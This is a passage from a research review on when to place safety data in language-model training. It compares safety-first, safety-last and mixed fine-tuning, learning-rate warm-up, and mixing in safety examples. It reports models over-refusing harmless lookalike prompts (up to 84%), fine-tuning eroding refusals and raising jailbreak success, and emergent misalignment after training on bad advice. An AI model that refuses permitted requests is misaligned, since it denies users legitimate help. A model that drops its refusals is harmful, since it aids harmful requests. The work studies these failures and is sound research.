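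If the developer then adds harmless questions about weapons, with helpful answers, at the end, training pushes B towards zero and the difference between the three models gradually disappears. Early data therefore has a lasting effect only if later data does little to correct what the model learned from it. Otherwise, the later data decides the outcome. The early-decision view is right about untrained hazards only if later data does little to correct the model's behaviour on them. This may well be the case, because by definition no later example corrects that behaviour directly.

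Minder and colleagues found that reflections spread throughout pretraining improved choices in moral dilemmas, while the same reflections in a final stage did not. This is nearly the opposite of Lu and colleagues' result, but they measured whether refusals survived DPO, which is a different behaviour from choosing between options in a dilemma. The best time in training to introduce safety data may depend on which behaviour the developer cares about.

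### Safety refusals before or after knowledge refusals

The closest published comparison of safety-first, safety-last and mixed fine-tuning comes from *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. Its authors fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on two kinds of data. One taught the models to decline questions they could not answer reliably. The other taught them to refuse unsafe requests but answer harmless ones that merely looked unsafe. Each model trained on the two datasets in both orders, and once on a shuffled mixture. Averaging the published figures over the three models gives:

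| | Before training | Safety first | Safety last | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (AdvBench) | 30% | 94% | 69% | 66% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused (XSTest) | 48% | 75% | 22% | 25% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68% | 56% | 67% | 61% |

Training on safety first produced the most refusals of every kind. The last stage explains part of this. Training on knowledge refusals alone left models refusing 55 to 69% of the harmless lookalikes, so ending with it probably undid the earlier training to answer them. But the last stage can't explain why the safety-first models also refused harmful requests most often. The effects of the two stages seem to have added up. On Llama, models refused 31% of AdvBench requests after knowledge training alone, 65% after safety training alone, and 95% after safety training followed by knowledge training.

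A possible reason is that training on either safety refusals or knowledge refusals strengthens a shared tendency to refuse. This is based on the paper's analysis of the models' activations, in which a classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals.

For a developer who wants a useful model, the comparison favours training on safety data last rather than first. Mixing the data comes close to safety last on refusals, but the model loses some general knowledge. The AdvBench figures need caution because, before training, Llama refused only 21% of those requests but 100% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which is a strange combination. All the test requests were of familiar kinds, so the results provide little evidence about which order would help most with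 untrained hazards.

Changing the order of ordinary tasks can affect safety too, but not consistently. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same four harmless datasets in two orders. When the researchers chose training examples at random, the attack success rate was 7.8% in the first order and 15.5% in the second. With a method that discourages changes to important weights, the first order had the higher rate, at 15.5% compared with 12.8%. The researchers' own method of choosing examples kept the rate at about 1% in both orders. How the training protects existing behaviour may matter more than the order of the tasks.

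### The effect of ten gentle steps

The clearest evidence that the first steps can affect the final model comes from an experiment that kept the data the same and made those steps smaller. The study that traced Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals to their opening tokens also measured how often the model gave harmful answers as it was fine-tuned on harmless tasks. Close to 90% of the increase in harmful answers came in the first ten steps. On a set of database queries, the rate rose from 1.5% to 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% after more than 600. On dialogue summaries, it reached 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end.

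The researchers suggest that the model had learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples went straight to the answer. Correcting this required large changes to the opening tokens, which may have disrupted refusals as well.

They then repeated the training with a learning-rate warm-up over the first ten steps. The table shows the final rate of harmful answers:

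| Fine-tuning data | No warm-up | Ten steps of warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% |
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% |

The models learned the harmless tasks just as well with the warm-up. The warm-up removed the equivalent of only four or five full-sized steps from runs of several hundred, so the total amount of training can't explain the difference. Intervening on the first ten steps changed the final result, which shows that the early steps had a causal effect.

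However, the experiment tests how a finished model loses its refusals, not how safety fine-tuning generalises. The cause may also be the optimiser rather than the data. The optimiser scales each update using running averages, which are unreliable until it has processed several batches, so starting at the full learning rate can do damage whatever the examples contain.

The warm-up made no difference when the training data itself was harmful. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that warm-ups of 5 to 80 steps barely changed how misaligned a model became after training on risky financial advice. A warm-up seems to prevent accidental damage, but it can't counteract data that keeps training the model toward harmful behavior.

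### Choosing an order in practice

A developer who accepts the early-decision view would begin with broad examples that explain why a request is harmful. The invented-language results support starting with clean data, and the two-feature network shows how a broad start can prevent a narrow habit from forming. Lu and colleagues found that critiques of unsafe answers protected refusals consistently, which gives some support to using explanations. Their text about norms did not, although it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. Kumar and colleagues found a modest average benefit when training moved from easy safety examples to hard ones, but they did not test the reverse order. If the early-decision view is wrong, later training may wash out the effect of the broad examples, as web text did in the order-swap experiment. The developer would lose little by repeating some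 of them later.

Mixing safety examples into the whole run fits the version of the open-outcome view in which the total amount of data matters more than its position. It is also sensible when it's unclear which view is right, because the broad examples then appear at the start, middle and end. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested how this affects behaviour outside the training domain by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on bad legal advice interleaved with safe examples. With 5% safe data, the score for general misalignment fell from 25.3 to 0.8, while misalignment on legal questions hardly changed. With 1%, the general score fell only to 12.6. Each figure comes from a single run.

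For ordinary fine-tuning, *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that making safety examples about 10% of the data is enough to preserve a model's existing safety. The choice of examples also matters, since *DataRx* (2026) found that mixing in randomly chosen ones worked inconsistently. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many safety examples made models reject harmless questions.

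Mixing in harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks can reduce unnecessary refusals. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the jailbreak prompts that most often fooled it. The attack success rate fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, but refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks rose from 22% to 84%. When they alternated the same jailbreak prompts with an equal number of harmless lookalikes, the refusal rate was 49% and the attack success rate was 5.1%. They did not test whether adding the lookalikes afterwards would have worked as well.

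The likely drawback of mixing is entanglement. Bruijns and colleagues' evenly mixed networks were the ones whose refusals spilled over, and the mixed models in the knowledge-refusal comparison lost some general ability. If the early-decision view is right, mixing also dilutes the broad examples in the steps that matter most.

Saving safety data for the end assumes that recent data dominates, which is one version of the open-outcome view. Lu and colleagues' order-swap result supports this approach, but only for the end of pretraining, and the knowledge-refusal comparison supports it mainly as a way to avoid excessive refusals. If early steps have already fixed a narrow rule, late examples may correct only the hazards they mention. The developer would then see good scores on those hazards and could miss the failure on others. Safety data also stops being last once a customer fine-tunes the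 model. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a useful stress test for this problem, which follows the safety stage with fine-tuning on 10,000 general prompts and no safety prompts.

The belief that early steps can do harm is reason enough to use a gentle warm-up. Ten smaller steps take almost no extra compute, so a developer loses little if that belief is wrong. A light first stage can also help the reinforcement learning that follows. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a lower learning rate and fewer epochs in its first supervised stage, and found that this preserved a greater variety of answers, which was crucial for later improvement. The main danger is relying on a warm-up to protect a model from bad data, which it did not do.

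Under both the early-decision view and the prior view, early behaviour should predict the final result, so it makes sense to test an early checkpoint on held-out hazards. Feng and colleagues' training recipes kept their ranking from early in the last stage to the end. But Wang and colleagues saw early changes in refusals fade, and Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned after they had learned most of their task. If the outcome can still change after an early test, a developer relying on that test could throw away a good run or trust a bad one. Repeating the test after every stage reduces this risk but requires more evaluation.

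Even a repeated test can miss differences that appear only with further training, as Lu and colleagues found. Before choosing between two checkpoints with equal scores, a developer could give a copy of each the same short run of DPO and test the held-out hazards again. Lu and colleagues saw a gap of 2.3 points after only about 160 steps of DPO, so the check need not take much compute, though confirming a gap that small would require several seeds.
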